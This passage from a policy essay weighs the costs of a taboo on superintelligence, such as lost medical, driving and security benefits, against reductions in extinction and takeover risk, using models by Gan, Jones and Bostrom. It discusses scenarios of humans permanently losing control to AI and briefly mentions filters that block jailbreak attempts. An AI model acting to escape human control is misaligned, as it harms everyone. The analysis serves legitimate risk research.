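208 × (3.77 − 0.67) ≈ 645.

The same method gives about 42 extra crashes with deaths or serious injuries. If a third of the passengers would have stayed at home or taken a train, and faced almost no risk, the estimates fall to about 380 extra injury crashes and 27 extra crashes with deaths or serious injuries. If the true human rate for injury crashes is only half of Waymo's estimate, the estimate of 645 extra injury crashes falls to about 250.

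A delay would lead to more deaths once the fleet of driverless cars was larger. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so driverless cars might eventually save up to a million lives a year. To do that, they would have to be affordable and safe on nearly every kind of road, and nobody has shown that they can be.

### Medicine, software flaws and safety research

Some of the best evidence for medical AI comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the support of AI software that scores each scan's risk. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is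 a better test of whether the software catches dangerous ones. That rate was 12 percent lower in the software group, but the difference could be due to chance.

Other medical software has done badly. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had missed two thirds of the cases at their hospital, despite raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. A little suspicion would be useful if it led hospitals to test such programs before relying on them.

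The mammogram and sepsis programs and the systems that drive cars are specialised, so a ban on new general-purpose models would hardly affect them. Such a ban could delay new medicines, but probably not by much at first. Even Bostrom, who has high hopes for medicine after superintelligence, doubts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that slightly weaker AI would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

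Finding software flaws depends more on general-purpose models. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems built on such models found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. But attackers can use the same capabilities. If everyone obeyed a ban on stronger models, neither attackers nor defenders would have them. Stigma might be worse, because a hospital might refuse an AI security tool that its attackers would use.

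Safety research has the strongest claim to need frontier models, since researchers want to study the systems they are worried about. AI has already helped with some of this work. In 2025 Anthropic used a model to write training examples for filters that block requests for help with weapons. In the company's tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick its chatbot from 86 percent to about 4 percent. They protect against misuse by people, which is a different problem from losing control of a superintelligence. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether building stronger AI for safety research would reduce the danger or add to it.

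### What a narrow taboo could miss

A taboo that spared every useful system might not prevent catastrophe. Companies could build systems just short of what it forbids, and the last step might be quick if AI was by then doing most of the research. The taboo might also be too weak. If Geoffrey Miller is right that moral outrage has to drive money and talent away from AI, mild disapproval of one hypothetical system won't stop companies from building it.

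Gan's model illustrates how much strictness could matter. It covers a leading company's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In one alternative, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples each year, if it starts a year late it needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to keep up the original pace, and can put more into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years.

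Gan caps the monthly risk and lets the company fall at most a year behind its full-speed schedule. No plan can meet both conditions if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply. A government would then have to accept a longer delay or more danger, and if it had adopted a narrow rule to spare customers, it would probably accept more danger.

### Comparing the two losses

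A taboo does more good than harm if

Δp × L > B,

where Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, and B is the benefit people forgo. Suppose the taboo lasts 20 years, the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, and only deaths count:

| Lives AI would have saved | Total over 20 years (B) | Δp needed to justify the taboo |
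|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 200,000 | 0.0025 percentage points |
| 1 million a year | 20 million | 0.25 percentage points |
| Everyone who would have died | 1.24 billion | 15.5 percentage points |

The last row uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and assumes that superintelligence would prevent all of them from the first day. The first two rows are closer to what ordinary AI might do, and they favour the view that an overbroad stigma prevents more harm than it causes. Even if Gan's scenario exaggerates the danger and the benefit of delay a hundredfold, its plan would lower the probability by 0.67 points, more than twice the reduction required in the second row.

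But the formula can justify almost any ban, because nobody can check a claim that a policy lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. It also compares a taboo only with no taboo. Suppose a narrow taboo would lower the risk from 10 to 7 percent and a broad one would lower it to 6. The extra point would save 80 million lives on average, probably more than ordinary AI would save in 20 years. If the broad taboo lowered the risk only to 8 percent, it would leave a higher risk of extinction than the narrow one and also lose the benefits of ordinary AI. That could happen if it turned users of ordinary AI against any taboo or, as Bostrom fears, drove development into military programmes and less cautious countries. The main question about overbreadth should therefore be whether it would strengthen or weaken the taboo, and there is little evidence on that.

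When economists count wealth as well as lives, the extinction risk they find acceptable depends heavily on how much people value getting richer. In slides by Jones (2025), people who always value a doubling of income equally would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction in return for much faster growth. Under more cautious assumptions, where each doubling matters less the richer people are, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less. It rises again to about 25 percent if AI also halves death rates, since people then weigh one risk of dying against another. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that a government acting for everyone might prefer never to build AI that outperforms people at all valuable work if it couldn't eliminate the extinction risk. That conclusion can change if there is no limit to how much better off wealth can make people.

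Spending on safety is easier to defend than either extreme. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, this value could justify spending 5 percent of national income each year, provided the spending works.

### Bostrom's case against long delays

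Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, he estimates, they could expect about 1,400. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it had a 1 percent chance of delivering 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the threshold would be 25 percent. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas many supporters of a taboo want to wait until it is safe.

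Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait. Let p be the risk today, m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waits:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% |
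|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting gains almost nothing if safety research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Bostrom finds that longer waits make sense if people care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives. He leans towards developing human-level AI quickly and pausing briefly before full use, because he expects researchers to learn most from the finished system. A taboo on development would prevent that research, but it would also prevent anyone from skipping the pause.

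These calculations leave out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he counted them and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the omission. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

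The objection about future generations is strong, since most people care what happens after they die. Asking for consent is also reasonable, though delay has risks too. People who are dying now might want to gamble on a cure, and a majority vote could deny them the chance.

### Which mistake can people undo?

Unlike extinction, a taboo on superintelligence can be reversed. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI takeover would be permanent even if humans survived. If a taboo turned out to be a mistake, people would lose the benefits only until they changed their minds, which took more than a decade for nuclear power. In the meantime, they might learn how dangerous superintelligence is. This is a good reason to accept a larger expected loss from a taboo than from an irreversible launch.

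But deaths during the wait would also be irreversible. Bostrom also warns that a pause could become permanent, particularly if it came from a political movement that stigmatised the idea of superintelligence. If leaders were always fairly young and healthy, they might keep deciding to wait a few more decades. Under a strict worldwide ban, no country could develop superintelligence and show the others that it was safe.

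Suppose a taboo lowers the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent but has a 10 percent chance of lasting forever. The taboo reduces humanity's chance of a future with safe superintelligence from 90 to 85.5 percent, but adds a 9.5 percent chance of surviving without superintelligence. It is worthwhile only if a future without superintelligence would be at least about half as good as one with it. Someone who thinks human life is already going well would easily accept that, but someone who thinks nearly all of the future's value depends on superintelligence would not.

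A law is less likely to become permanent if it states what would end it, as California's freeway ban does. The Future of Life Institute's statement also sets two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and public support. A taboo might make these harder to meet, because people who feel that building superintelligence is simply wrong may not want to hear evidence that it has become safe.
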